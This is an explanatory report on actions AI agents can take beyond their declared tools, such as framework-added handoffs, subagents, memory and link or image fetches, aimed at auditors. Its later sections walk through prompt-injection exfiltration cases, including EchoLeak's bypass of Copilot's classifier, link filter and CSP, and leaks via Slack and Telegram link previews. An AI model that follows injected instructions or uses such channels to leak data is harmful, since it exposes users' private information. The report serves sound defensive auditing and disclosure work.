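# Actions AI Agents Can Take Outside Their Declared Tools

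## What counts as an action, and why a tool list is incomplete

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as looking up a record, editing a file or sending an email, and reading the result of each before continuing. The model itself only produces text, so it relies on tools to act. These are operations that a developer has described to it by name, purpose and input format. People who want to know what an agent can do usually read the list of these tools, and researchers take a similar approach. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, treats an agent's tools as defining its action space, the range of actions open to it.

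A tool list is a sensible first approximation of the actions an agent can take, but it covers only what the model can request. The software around the model also opens network connections, runs commands and writes files, and much of that activity is not on any tool list.

### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to agents, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses a weather lookup as its example, which is useful here because nothing about it looks dangerous.

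1. The agent's software requests the server's list of tools. The server returns an entry with a name, `get_weather`, a short description, and an input schema, a machine-readable format that here requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code.
2. The agent framework sends this entry to the model along with the user's question. A framework is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests.
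3. The model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the value "New York", then stops generating.
4. The framework reads the request and forwards it to the MCP server.
5. Code inside the server, the handler, looks up the weather. For most real weather tools that means a further request to a forecasting service.
6. The server returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy). The framework adds it to the conversation and runs the model again, which either answers the user or requests another tool.

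Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the schema and the result, but never the handler's code. If the handler also stores every city name in a database, that is hidden from both the model and a person reading the tool list.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and some code execution, on its own servers. It may carry out several operations in a row before the developer's application receives any response. The response lists what ran, but by then the operations have usually finished.

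### The software around the call

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. The harness includes the framework, the settings, the permissions, the connected programs and any hooks, which are commands or functions the harness runs automatically at set events. It also includes skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. A skill need not add anything to the tool list, since the model can run its scripts through a general-purpose tool it already has.

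An agent's loop does more than relay tool calls, whether developers take it from a library or write it themselves. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, studied five library frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT), which supply workflow orchestration, state management, tool integration and execution control. By contrast, Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven systems imported a general-purpose framework.

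de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, builds this into the definition. A system counts as a harness only if it has at least one control mechanism, such as a limit, a check or a fixed action, that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. Not every such mechanism matters here. A cap on spending changes nothing outside the program, whereas a fixed step that saves a file does.

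The rest of the harness can also act before, during and after the weather call. A start-up hook may run before the call. The server's entry for the tool can include the web address of an icon, and a program that displays the icon has to fetch it from a host the server's author picked. During the call, a marker in the schema can make the agent's software copy an input value into the header of the web request, where proxies along the route can read it. The specification warns server developers against marking passwords this way. Some harnesses also write a trace, a running record of each step. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, traces its loop, tools and hooks, and includes an exporter for those records. After the call, the result may contain a link that the agent's software can fetch. If the model's answer includes a web address, the chat program may request that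 page to build a link preview before anyone clicks.

### Channels and what sets them off

An *action channel* is any route by which a running agent can change something or send information out. The weather tool is one, despite the "get" in its name, because it sends the city's name off the machine. A *declared tool* is an operation listed for the model by name, description and input format. An *implicit channel* is an action channel missing from that list. If it is also missing from the documentation available to the user or auditor, it is an *undocumented channel*. Usage reporting that a vendor explains on its privacy page is therefore implicit but documented. An agent's *action surface* is the set of all its action channels in a particular deployment.

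It helps to sort channels by trigger:

- **The model chooses the action.** It outputs a request for `get_weather`, or for a handoff, which passes the conversation to another agent.
- **The model's output triggers other software.** A chat program fetches a preview of a link in a reply, or an editor reacts to a settings file that the model has just changed.
- **The action needs no model output.** A start-up hook runs, or a usage report goes out on a timer.

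The same mechanism can fall into different categories depending on what triggers it. A hook that runs when a session opens runs without the model doing anything, while a hook attached to file edits runs because the model edited a file.

Sorting actions this way matters because each kind needs a different remedy. A developer can instruct the model not to use a tool and test whether it complies. Instructing it never to write links is a clumsy way to stop previews, because a program fetches them automatically, without a request from the model. Instructions to the model don't affect a timed usage report, which only a setting or a network rule can stop.

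### Measuring what the list leaves out

Let D be the set of declared channels and A the set of actual ones. The *undercount* is A − D, everything the agent can do that the list omits. The *coverage* of the list is the share of actual channels that it includes:

coverage = |A ∩ D| / |A|

An imaginary office agent has four declared tools, which write a file, send an email, create a calendar event and look up the weather. Its deployment adds link previews in the chat window, usage reports to the software's vendor, and a start-up hook that rewrites a settings file. A then has seven members, of which D contains four, so the undercount is three and coverage is 4/7, or 57%. A fifth declared tool whose password had expired would enlarge D but leave coverage unchanged, because the ratio measures omissions and ignores declared tools that don't work.

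It also moves a great deal with the unit of counting, as the same agent shows.

| Unit | Members of A | Also in D | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or mechanism | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Effect (change files, message people, change the calendar, send data to a server) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Destination (disk, mail server, calendar server, weather service, any web host named in a reply, vendor's server) | 6 | 4 | 67% |

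All three figures are correct, but a coverage figure means very little unless its unit is given. The list looks complete when actions are counted by effect, because it already includes a tool that changes files and another that sends data to a server. Someone worried about where customer data ends up should count destinations instead.

The agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined range from one built-in tool to more than 109. Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a command shell, through which the model can run almost anything the machine permits, so the shortest tool list in the study gives a reader almost no information about what the agent can do. Classifying tools by their effects avoids this problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts the 18 tools of an office assistant into four effects, one of which is reading without changing anything, partly because a rule about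 effects written for a calendar can also apply to a shop.

D is also hard to specify. Hermes, another agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, registers 69 tools and shows the model a selection that depends on the platform. Pi builds seven and exposes four by default. OpenCode removes its usual editing tools for GPT-family models and gives them a different one. Under the MCP specification, a server may return different tools to callers with different permissions, and the list may change over time. An auditor therefore has to record which list they used, the configuration it came from and the date.

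A depends on the deployment in the same way. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access in MCP servers, fixes the server version, launch settings, workspace and starting files before it defines what a tool does. For a tool t called with input a, E(t, a) is the set of effects on files. Reach(t) is the union of those sets over every input an attacker could steer, and B(t; d) is the scope the tool ought to have in deployment d. A tool fails the test when Reach(t) includes an effect outside B(t; d). This is close to computing A − D within a single tool. For example, a tool meant for a single code repository fails if it can also open password files elsewhere on the disk, even though it is a declared tool.

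### Four questions for every channel

Whatever the unit, an auditor can put the same questions to each channel:

1. What triggers it?
2. Which program carries it out?
3. What can it change or send, and to where?
4. Which log records it?

The model's request triggers the weather call, the MCP server carries it out, a city name goes to a forecasting service, and the agent's transcript records the request. Any record of where the server sends the city afterwards would be in the server's own logs, if it keeps any. By contrast, text in a reply triggers a link preview, the chat program or its operator's server makes the request, and the full web address goes to whichever host the link names. The agent's transcript shows the link but no sign that anything fetched it. Where an action is recorded deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an auditor who reads only transcripts will conclude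 that such channels do not exist.

### A declared format is not a guarantee

Declared tools are less well understood than this report has assumed so far. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of MCP tools, distinguishes the schema, which the agent's software reads, from the handler, which performs the tool's action. MCP leaves most enforcement, including input validation and limits on what a tool can do, to each server. For example, the schema for `get_weather` specifies that the location is text, but not where that text goes.

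Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, an Internet-Draft (a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force), sets out the problem with some precision. A declaration is interface information that the provider publishes. A contract adds a stable identity for the interface, a defined relation between declared and observed behaviour, and consequences when the two diverge. Pelov finds that MCP supplies declarations without the rest:

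- A provider cannot signal that a tool's schemas describe its interface completely. A schema that accepts any object at all is as valid as a strict one.
- The party that writes the schema is the party whose behaviour it describes, and nobody else attests that the two match.
- Declarations have no version number or digest (a short fingerprint of the content), so the entry a reviewer approved may differ from the entry in force when the call happens.
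- Errors come back as free text, with no field for side effects the tool had already caused before it failed.

Pelov examined the November 2025 version of the standard. The July 2026 version still has no version or digest field in its tool definition and still only recommends that the agent's software check results against the schema.

MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only hints. In a March 2026 post, MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and they direct anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing, which isolates the running program (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Mismatches can also occur without dishonesty. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error if the model edits a file it has not read, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code in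 the tool that tracks reading.

Pelov's draft is a problem statement and deliberately proposes no mechanism. The kind of contracts it describes would help with declared tools, but not with the link preview that follows the weather report, because the preview isn't part of any tool.

### With an attacker and without one

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes the model follow instructions its user did not give. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user asking a coding assistant to set up a project from the web. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's introductory file for any AI to download and run a program. The framework places that file in the same context as the user's request, the model cannot reliably tell the two apart, and it requests the command. The survey recommends treating model output as untrusted code,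 validating it before anything executes it, and not relying on any single safeguard.

Implicit channels can lead an auditor to underestimate the risk of data theft. The MCP maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An auditor who finds no sending tool on the list may conclude that the agent can't communicate externally. But if the chat program fetches link previews, it can, and an attacker only needs to inject an instruction that gets the model to write a link with the private data in its address.

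Many leaks happen without an attacker. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's input before the call, to prevent "malicious or accidental" leaks, but that safeguard works only when there is a tool call. Suppose a support agent sends a customer a link to a courier's tracking page, and the URL includes the order number. If the chat program previews links, the courier's server receives that number whether or not the customer clicks.

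## Control actions and tools that frameworks add

A developer who writes one tool can end up with an agent that has nine. In June 2026, the introductory example for Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made harness for long tasks, was a weather agent whose source code passed one function, `get_weather`, to the harness. The harness gives the model that tool and eight others: six for listing, reading, writing, editing and searching files, one for keeping a to-do list (`write_todos`) and one for starting other agents (`task`). If the developer attaches a sandbox for running commands, the harness also adds a command shell, `execute`.

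These added tools count as declared tools because the harness lists them for the model, but they don't appear in the developer's own code, where many people would look first. Frameworks also add actions that aren't on the model's list, such as saving old messages to a file.

### How a conversation reaches a second agent

The agent that receives a handoff is usually a specialist. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the JavaScript guide to the company's Agents SDK (software development kit) as of June 2026, gives the example of a customer support app with separate agents for bookings, refunds and common questions. Suppose a shop has a triage agent, whose only ordinary tool looks up orders, and a refund agent, whose tool pays money back. The triage agent can still bring about a payment:

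1. The developer names the refund agent in the triage agent's `handoffs` option. The SDK turns that entry into a tool, `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and shows it to the triage agent's model beside the order lookup.
2. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The model looks up the order, and the result, which includes her address, joins the conversation.
3. The model requests `transfer_to_refund_agent`. If the developer has defined an input format, it attaches a small payload, such as the reason "duplicate_charge" and a high priority.
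4. The SDK parses the payload and runs `onHandoff`, a function that the developer may have supplied.
5. The SDK collects the conversation history, by default all of it, and applies a filter if the developer has set one.
6. The refund agent's model runs with its own instructions and tools. It requests the refund, and the payment tool sends the money.
7. The refund agent replies to the customer directly.

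The function in step 4 can take actions of its own. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* (February 2026) suggests using it to start fetching data as soon as the handoff begins. A handoff can therefore trigger a database query that neither model requested and that isn't in either model's tool list.

To work out what an agent can reach, an auditor has to follow the handoffs. If T(a) is the set of agent a's own tools and H(a) is the set of agents it can hand off to, its reach is

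R(a) = T(a) ∪ R(b₁) ∪ R(b₂) ∪ …, for every b in H(a)

The triage agent has no payment tool, but it can cause a payment by handing off to the refund agent. If the refund agent could hand off to an agent that closes accounts, the triage agent could also cause an account to be closed, through two handoffs.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) arranges its agents in a tree. According to Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* (April 2026), transfers work by default once an agent has sub-agents. The model calls `transfer_to_agent` with an agent's name, and ADK's AutoFlow component intercepts the call, finds that agent in the tree and switches execution to it. The target can be a sub-agent, a parent or a sibling, depending on the configuration. *Transfer Control*, a third-party guide, adds that a developer can block transfers up to the parent but cannot stop a parent from delegating to its own children.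 Unless a developer blocks upward transfers, a minor specialist agent can reach every tool in the tree by transferring control up to its parent and then down another branch.

An auditor can learn little about an agent's reach by counting its transfer tools. HexDocs' *ADK.Tool.TransferToAgent*, which documents a version of the kit in the Elixir programming language, compares two designs. Google's Python kit shows the model one transfer tool with a fixed list of permitted names, while the Elixir version creates a separate tool for each target. An agent with ten specialists has one transfer tool under the first design and ten under the second, but it can transfer to the same ten specialists in either case.

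Approval rules work best when the developer attaches them to the dangerous tool itself. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), whose program *AGENTFLOW* recovers handoffs from source code, give the example of a research agent that can only search the web but can hand off to an operations agent that sends email. The email tool requires approval for every call, so the rule holds whichever agent started the chain. Checks on the conversation offer less protection. In OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails, which check incoming text, run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither runs directly before the refund in step 6.

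### What the second agent gets to read

The receiving agent in OpenAI's SDK sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer filters it. In the shop, that includes the customer's address and anything else the order lookup returned. The refund agent would also read any instruction someone had planted in the order's delivery notes. Dividing tools between agents gives little protection against prompt injection when the agent with the payment tool reads everything the first agent read.

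OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.6.0 of the Python SDK packed the conversation history into a single assistant message, and that version 0.7.0 made this optional and off by default. The SDK also includes a filter called `remove_all_tools`, which deletes tool calls from the history but, despite its name, doesn't remove the next agent's tools. Before version 0.13.0, the filter missed some MCP and reasoning items, so a developer who used it could still have passed some of those items on.

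Context7's *adk python*, an aggregated code reference, shows a setting in Google's kit that gives an agent either the default history or none.

### Delegation that returns a result

Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes two operations in Docker's agent software. The `handoff` operation passes the conversation to another agent, which continues directly with the user. With `transfer_task`, the first agent keeps the conversation, delegates a piece of work to another agent and collects the result. An agent that does delegated work for another agent is called a subagent.

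In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, developers must turn on delegation. CrewAI's *Collaboration* (July 2026) says that setting `allow_delegation=True` gives an agent one tool for delegating work to a coworker and another for asking a coworker a question. Each tool takes the coworker's name, the task or question, and some context. The model writes the context and may include anything it has seen, but the tools don't automatically copy the whole conversation. CrewAI also warns that agents can delegate back and forth indefinitely, and recommends turning delegation off for specialists.

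As of December 2026, LangChain's Deep Agents harness gives an agent a general-purpose subagent to delegate to, unless the developer supplies one with the same name. This subagent starts with only a task description and returns one final report. Since version 0.7.13, a developer can instead define a subagent that inherits the parent's conversation and, by default, all the tools the developer passed to the parent.

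Subagents also make an agent's actions harder to trace. If a subagent makes ten web searches, the main agent receives only a summary. Someone reading the main conversation sees the call to `task` and that summary, but needs the subagent's own trace to find out what it searched for.

Limits on the main agent may not carry over to its subagents. If a developer restricts the main agent to chosen file tools, the general-purpose subagent inherits that restriction, but according to LangChain's October 2026 overview, subagents defined as a list of settings don't. For example, if a developer removes `write_file` from the main agent and defines a code-reviewing subagent this way without repeating the restriction, the main agent can start the reviewer, which can still write files.

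Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, is more restrictive about the tools it gives some subagents. UK AISI's *Deep Agent* lists three default subagents. The research and planning subagents get tools for reading and searching files, while the general one inherits the parent agent's tools.

### Memory, later work and the end of a run

Frameworks also save information without being asked to by a model. In CrewAI, a developer turns on memory for a crew, a team of agents, with `memory=True`. According to CrewAI's *Memory* (May 2026), the crew then extracts separate facts from the output after each task and stores them. Before each task, the agent retrieves relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. All the agents in a crew share this memory unless one has its own, so information can pass between them without a handoff.

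When a fact to be saved closely resembles a stored one (similarity above 0.85 by default), a language model decides whether to keep, update or delete the old record, so finishing an ordinary task can erase an earlier memory. The crew also needs an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. The default provider is OpenAI, so the text of a saved fact leaves the machine unless the developer picks a local provider such as Ollama.

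*CrewAI Memory*, an independent review of the source code from May 2026, found that crews with memory also give agents a tool called "Search memory" and, unless the memory is read-only, another called "Save to memory". Crews also save to memory automatically, without a tool call, so removing only the "Save to memory" tool would not stop the automatic saving. A read-only memory stops both kinds of saving.

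Deep Agents writes files when a conversation gets long. By default, the harness summarises older messages when the conversation reaches 85% of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once (Runkle, 2026, *Deep Agents v0.7*). According to LangChain's December 2026 reference, it first saves the originals to a file under `/conversation_history/` so that the agent can reopen them. It also moves very large tool results into files. The developer's choice of storage determines whether those files are in temporary storage or on a real disk. A customer's address from a long support chat could end up on disk even though the model never called `write_file`.

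Some frameworks let an agent start or resume work without a new message from the user. Deep Agents can start subagents in the background and continue without waiting for them. If such a subagent finishes while its parent is idle, LangChain's Agent Server can start a new run of the parent, though LangChain warns that this behaviour may change. LangChain's managed service also runs agents on schedules. An auditor who asks what triggers each channel therefore needs to consider finished subagents and schedules as well as user requests.

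A framework can also ask the user a question. Since version 1.4.0 of its main library, LangChain has supported MCP servers that request input during a call. The framework pauses the run, shows the question to a person, and returns the answer to the server. The server starts this exchange, and the answer sends information out of the agent, possibly to a company the user has never heard of.

Ending a run is the simplest control action. The model usually does it by answering without requesting another tool. In Google's kit, a loop agent repeats its sub-agents until it reaches a limit or one of them returns an event marked `escalate`. In a loop, this mark means "stop" rather than a call for help. Stopping doesn't itself change anything outside the program, but it may trigger other actions. For example, CrewAI completes any pending memory saves when a crew finishes.

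### Tools that arrive during a session

A model's list of tools may change during a conversation. Version 1.5 of LangChain's library lets developers add tools partway through a conversation with supported models. In OpenAI's SDK, developers can use `isEnabled` to attach a condition to a handoff, so the transfer tool appears only in some runs.

As with OpenCode, changing the model can change the tools. Deep Agents stopped including `write_todos` by default in July 2026, but its settings for OpenAI's Codex models still add it. A developer who switches to one of those models gets the tool without editing the tool list.

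Deep Agents gives the model a short description of each skill at the start and loads the full instructions only when a task needs them. It reads the set of skills once per conversation and keeps that copy. If the skills folder changes after a conversation starts, an auditor who checks the folder may find skills that the agent in that conversation cannot use, or miss skills that it still can.

### Text that becomes an action

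The transfers described so far start with a structured request, as the weather call did. A framework can also treat ordinary text as a command. If the model's reply contains a block of code, such a framework extracts the block, runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The model can therefore run code even if its list of tools doesn't include one for doing so.

When a framework runs code that appears in a model's messages, an example is hard to tell from an instruction, because a model explaining a script to a user may produce exactly the same text as a model trying to run it. Prompt injection also becomes easier, since an attacker only has to get the model to repeat code from a page it has read, not to choose a tool. Developers can reduce the risk by accepting code only from particular agents, asking a person before each run and isolating the environment where the code runs.

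With a structured call, the framework can reject an unknown tool, check the inputs and ask for approval before anything happens, though it may not do all of this by default. OpenAI notes that if a handoff's schema is written with Zod, a validation library, the SDK checks the payload before `onHandoff` runs, whereas a plain JSON Schema only describes the expected payload to the model. Parsing was a common cause of bugs in the 5,669 reports that Zhu and colleagues classified, as were interfaces, configuration and the conversion of data between formats. In 76% of the reports, the main symptom was incorrect behaviour, which is harder to notice than a crash.

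Deep Agents has an optional design that falls between the two. The model makes a structured call to a tool named `eval`, but the input is a JavaScript program. If the agent also has subagents, that program can start them in loops and in parallel unless the developer sets `subagents=False`. In LangChain's built-in prompt for this tool, the word "workflow" in a request counts as a signal to organise the work this way. Users who know this can use the word deliberately, but someone who asks for a review of the company's hiring workflow could presumably start many subagents by accident.

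One agent's output can become part of another agent's instructions without any code. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a setting called `output_key` saves an agent's final answer under a chosen name, and another agent's instructions can contain a placeholder for it. In Google's example, one agent finds the capital of France and saves "Paris", which the framework inserts into the next agent's instructions. If the first agent had summarised a hostile web page, the framework would insert that summary instead.

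### One shell, many effects

A command shell counts as one tool, but a model can use it to delete files, install software, send data to any server the machine can reach, or start another agent. Replacing six file tools with one shell therefore shortens the tool list while greatly extending what the agent can do. Mini-SWE-Agent, discussed earlier, is the extreme case because its only tool is a shell.

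Rules written for other tools often don't apply to the shell. Deep Agents lets a developer forbid its file tools from reading a file of passwords, but LangChain states that these permissions don't apply to sandboxes with a shell, where a command could read the same file. (Even for the file tools, anything that no rule mentions is allowed.) Similarly, a developer can require approval for every call to `edit_file`, but a shell command that edits a file is a call to `execute`, which needs its own approval rule.

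The Deep Agents README summarises LangChain's approach as "trust the LLM", with limits enforced by the tools and the sandbox. For a shell, the sandbox matters most, so a useful inventory entry would describe the files the shell can open, the passwords and keys it can find, and the servers it can contact. An entry of "runs commands" would not distinguish one shell from another.

Some tools that run code are more limited. The JavaScript interpreter in Deep Agents has no shell, no network access and no direct access to files. But a program running in it can start the general-purpose subagent, which has file tools by default, so an auditor also has to check the tools of any subagent the program can start.

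Counting tools can hide changes in what an agent can do, as version 0.7 of Deep Agents shows. The July 2026 release removed `write_todos` from the defaults and added `delete`, which can remove a directory and its contents. With a sandbox that supports deletion, the harness supplied nine tools both before and after the release. The release also changed `write_file` to overwrite existing files instead of returning an error. Comparing the two lists of tool names would reveal `delete` but not the change to `write_file`.

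### The defaults compared

The table lists the main additions in four frameworks, with the month of the documentation.

| Framework | What it adds | On by default? | Does the model see a tool? | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (February and June 2026) | Handoffs | No, the developer names each target | Yes, one per target | Remove the target or disable it with `isEnabled` |
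| Google ADK (April 2026) | Transfers between agents | Yes, once an agent has sub-agents | Yes, `transfer_to_agent` | Block transfers to the parent or siblings; to stop transfers to a sub-agent, remove it |
| CrewAI (July 2026) | Delegation and questions to coworkers | No | Yes, two tools | Set `allow_delegation=False` |
| CrewAI (May 2026) | Crew memory | No | Not for automatic saving | Leave out `memory=True`, or make the memory read-only |
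| Deep Agents (October 2026) | File tools, including `delete` where storage supports it | Yes | Yes | Hide them with `excluded_tools`, or list the ones to keep |
| Deep Agents (December 2026) | General-purpose subagent | Yes | Yes, `task` | Disable it in the harness profile and supply no other synchronous subagents |
| Deep Agents (December 2026) | Saving old messages to a file | Yes, in long conversations | No | Replace the default summarising component |

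Hiding a tool in Deep Agents removes it from the model's list but leaves the component that provides it in place. The harness does not allow that component to be removed because it also supports memory, skills and the handling of long conversations.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is harder to place in such a table. OpenAI (2026) says, in a guide for developers who want to switch to its own kit, that many applications built on the Claude Agent SDK load project instructions and skills and expose file, shell and web tools. This is a competitor's account of common practice, and it doesn't establish which of those features are on by default.

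Framework designers have good reasons for adding these actions. LangChain recommends subagents mainly because they keep long search results and files from crowding out the rest of a conversation. Its file tools can also be safer than a shell, because they return results in a fixed structure and obey permission rules. Google's *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* argues that automatic routing is convenient. A developer describes a billing specialist and a technical specialist, and the framework routes each customer to the right one. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* is more reserved and advises splitting off an agent only when the next stage needs different instructions, tools or policy.

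Developers can test whether a particular default helps, and the answer may change as models improve. Runkle reports that agents did slightly better, at lower cost, without the to-do tool that Deep Agents had been adding for everyone. Together, the changes in version 0.7 cut the fixed text sent to the model by 65%, and tests on four models found no clear change in performance. UK AISI tells developers to compare its version with a simpler agent before relying on it.

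Until that release, unwanted defaults were hard to remove. On LangChain's forum, a user asked in *Removing some default middleware from deepagents* whether they could remove the to-do component, and the reply was "Not at this time." In another thread, *Is there anyway that I can remove grep, glob, write_todos, task*, someone explained that `write_todos` came from the underlying LangChain library, not Deep Agents itself. Runkle says more control over the defaults was users' top request in the six months before version 0.7.

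Official documentation covers every addition in the table, so none is an undocumented channel in this report's sense. However, the documentation is inconsistent, which makes it harder to find them all. LangChain's December 2026 reference lists eight default tools for Deep Agents and omits `delete`, which the changelog and the October overview both include. The reference also says that `execute` returns an error without a sandbox, while the overview says that the harness removes `execute` from the tool list. An auditor can settle both points by recording the tool list that the running agent sends to its model.

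## Requests made when replies and files are displayed

An auditor who records every tool on a running agent's list will miss the requests that other programs make when they display the model's output. One example is the link preview described earlier. A chat program may also download a picture to display in a reply, and a code editor may fetch a file mentioned in a document the agent has just written. Any of these requests can send private data to a server the user has never heard of.

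### How an address carries data

A web address names the server to contact and can include further text for it, such as a product number or a search term. Whoever writes the address chooses that text, and the server receives it even if no matching page exists. Websites commonly log requested addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the server's owner can read the text later.

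Suppose a support agent has looked up a customer's order and its reply includes an image:

1. The model writes the reply in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. One line refers to an image by its web address, and the address contains the order number.
2. The framework passes the reply to the chat program. The model hasn't requested a tool, so the framework has no tool input to check and no call to hold for approval.
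3. The chat program turns the Markdown into formatted text and reaches the image.
4. It requests the image from the host in the address, which receives the order number as part of the request.
5. The host logs the address and returns a picture, which may be a single pixel.

The customer sees a normal reply, or one with a broken picture. As with link previews, the transcript has no record of the download.

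An image can leak data without an attacker. For example, some web services draw a chart from figures in the image's address, so an agent that uses one to illustrate a sales report sends the sales figures to that service.

### Who makes the request

In the steps above, the chat program ran in the customer's browser, so the request came from the customer's device. The chat program's developer can restrict such requests with a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the sources a browser may load material from for a page. A company can also block the request if the device is on its network.

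A messaging service such as Slack opens links from its own servers to generate previews, so neither the user's device nor the agent's machine contacts the linked host. Only the message to Slack, a destination the company has presumably approved, passes through a firewall around the agent. Blocking the preview requires a setting on the message or in the messaging program.

The agent's vendor may also make the request from its own servers, as happens when Claude calls the `web_fetch` tool to read a page. Because `web_fetch` is a declared tool, the transcript shows the call. Like `get_weather`, it sends information out as well as bringing it in. OpenAI warns that software can also make requests in the background when it loads an embedded image or previews a link.

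| Who makes the request | Where to look for a record | Where to block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | The browser, or the company's network logs | The chat program's CSP, or the company's network |
| The messaging service | The service's own logs | The preview setting for the message or program |
| The agent vendor's server | The transcript, if there was a tool call; otherwise the vendor's logs | The vendor's address rules, or the developer's list of allowed domains |

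The receiving host always has a record, but when data has leaked that host may belong to the attacker.

### Images in chat replies

HuggingChat is an AI chat app from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security company PromptArmor found that the app loaded images from any site that a model's reply linked to. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack that uses this behavior. A user uploads a confidential file of quarterly results and adds a web page of customer reviews that contains hidden text for the model to the same chat. When the user asks how to win back an unhappy reviewer, the model's reply includes a one-pixel image whose address contains the revenue and cost figures. The user's browser requests the image, and the figures appear in the attacker's log.

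PromptArmor reported the flaw on December 1, 2025, and published it after Hugging Face's security team did not respond. It recommended a strong Content Security Policy (CSP) and said the app should load outside images only after showing the user the full address and getting approval.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security got past protections of this sort in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it from public accounts in *EchoLeak*.

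An outsider emails an employee disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes an image address containing confidential text, and the employee's program tries to display the image. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't open a link, although they do have to use Copilot.

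Three safeguards should have stopped it:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text. The email read like a request to a human colleague, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only some of them.
- A CSP stopped the browser from loading images from unapproved hosts. One approved host belonged to Microsoft Teams and ran a preview service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams and Teams contacted the attacker.

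Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker's log would contain a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's network address. If the request came from Microsoft's servers, the victim's employer would see only traffic to Microsoft in its network logs, which is unlikely to raise suspicion.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on June 11. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers needed to do nothing. It also gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers could hardly have fixed the flaw themselves, since the classifier, the filter and the list of approved hosts were all Microsoft's.

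On December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three new methods, collectively called ReLeak, that are similar to the earlier zero-click attacks on Copilot.

### Link previews in messaging programs

A link preview can trigger a request even when a reply contains only a web address and no image. Security researcher Johann Rehberger explained the risk in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, on the blog Embrace The Red. The post quotes Slack's documentation, which states that Slack by default previews all links in messages from users and from apps, a process Slack calls "unfurling". Rehberger posted a link through a Slack app and found a request in the linked site's log from a program identifying itself as "Slackbot-LinkExpanding". A prompt injection could therefore cause Slack's servers to send out earlier parts of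 a chatbot's conversation.

Willison had been writing about prompt injection for almost two years when he described link unfurling as a vulnerability "I hadn't thought about before" (Willison, 2024). His short post, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, recommends Rehberger's article of the same title.

Link previews were designed for links that people share with each other. Someone who pastes a link into a chat has usually seen the page and wants others to see it too. When an agent writes the link, perhaps nobody has seen the page, and the model may have just made up the address.

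In February 2026, PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that the problem affected OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can message through Telegram and other programs. PromptArmor reported that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used with Telegram. It set up a public test site that records any preview request it receives, along with the data in the address. One log PromptArmor published contains a name and an API key, a password that programs use. When link previews were off, the same experiment sent nothing to the site.

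The fix is to set `linkPreview: false` in the Telegram section of OpenClaw's settings file. Link previews were still on by default in August 2026, according to *Telegram*, OpenClaw's own guide. The channel is therefore implicit but documented. However, the documentation is easy to misread. It describes the setting as one that "disables automatic entity detection for rich text", which gives readers little reason to connect it with data leaving the chat. The guide also uses "preview" for partial replies that OpenClaw posts and then edits while the model is still working. A separate setting controls those, and turning them off doesn't affect link previews.

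Telegram can also display an OpenClaw agent's text before anyone in a group has addressed the agent. When the agent joins an allowed group, it posts a model-written introduction based on the group's title, description and pinned message, unless the owner has turned introductions off.

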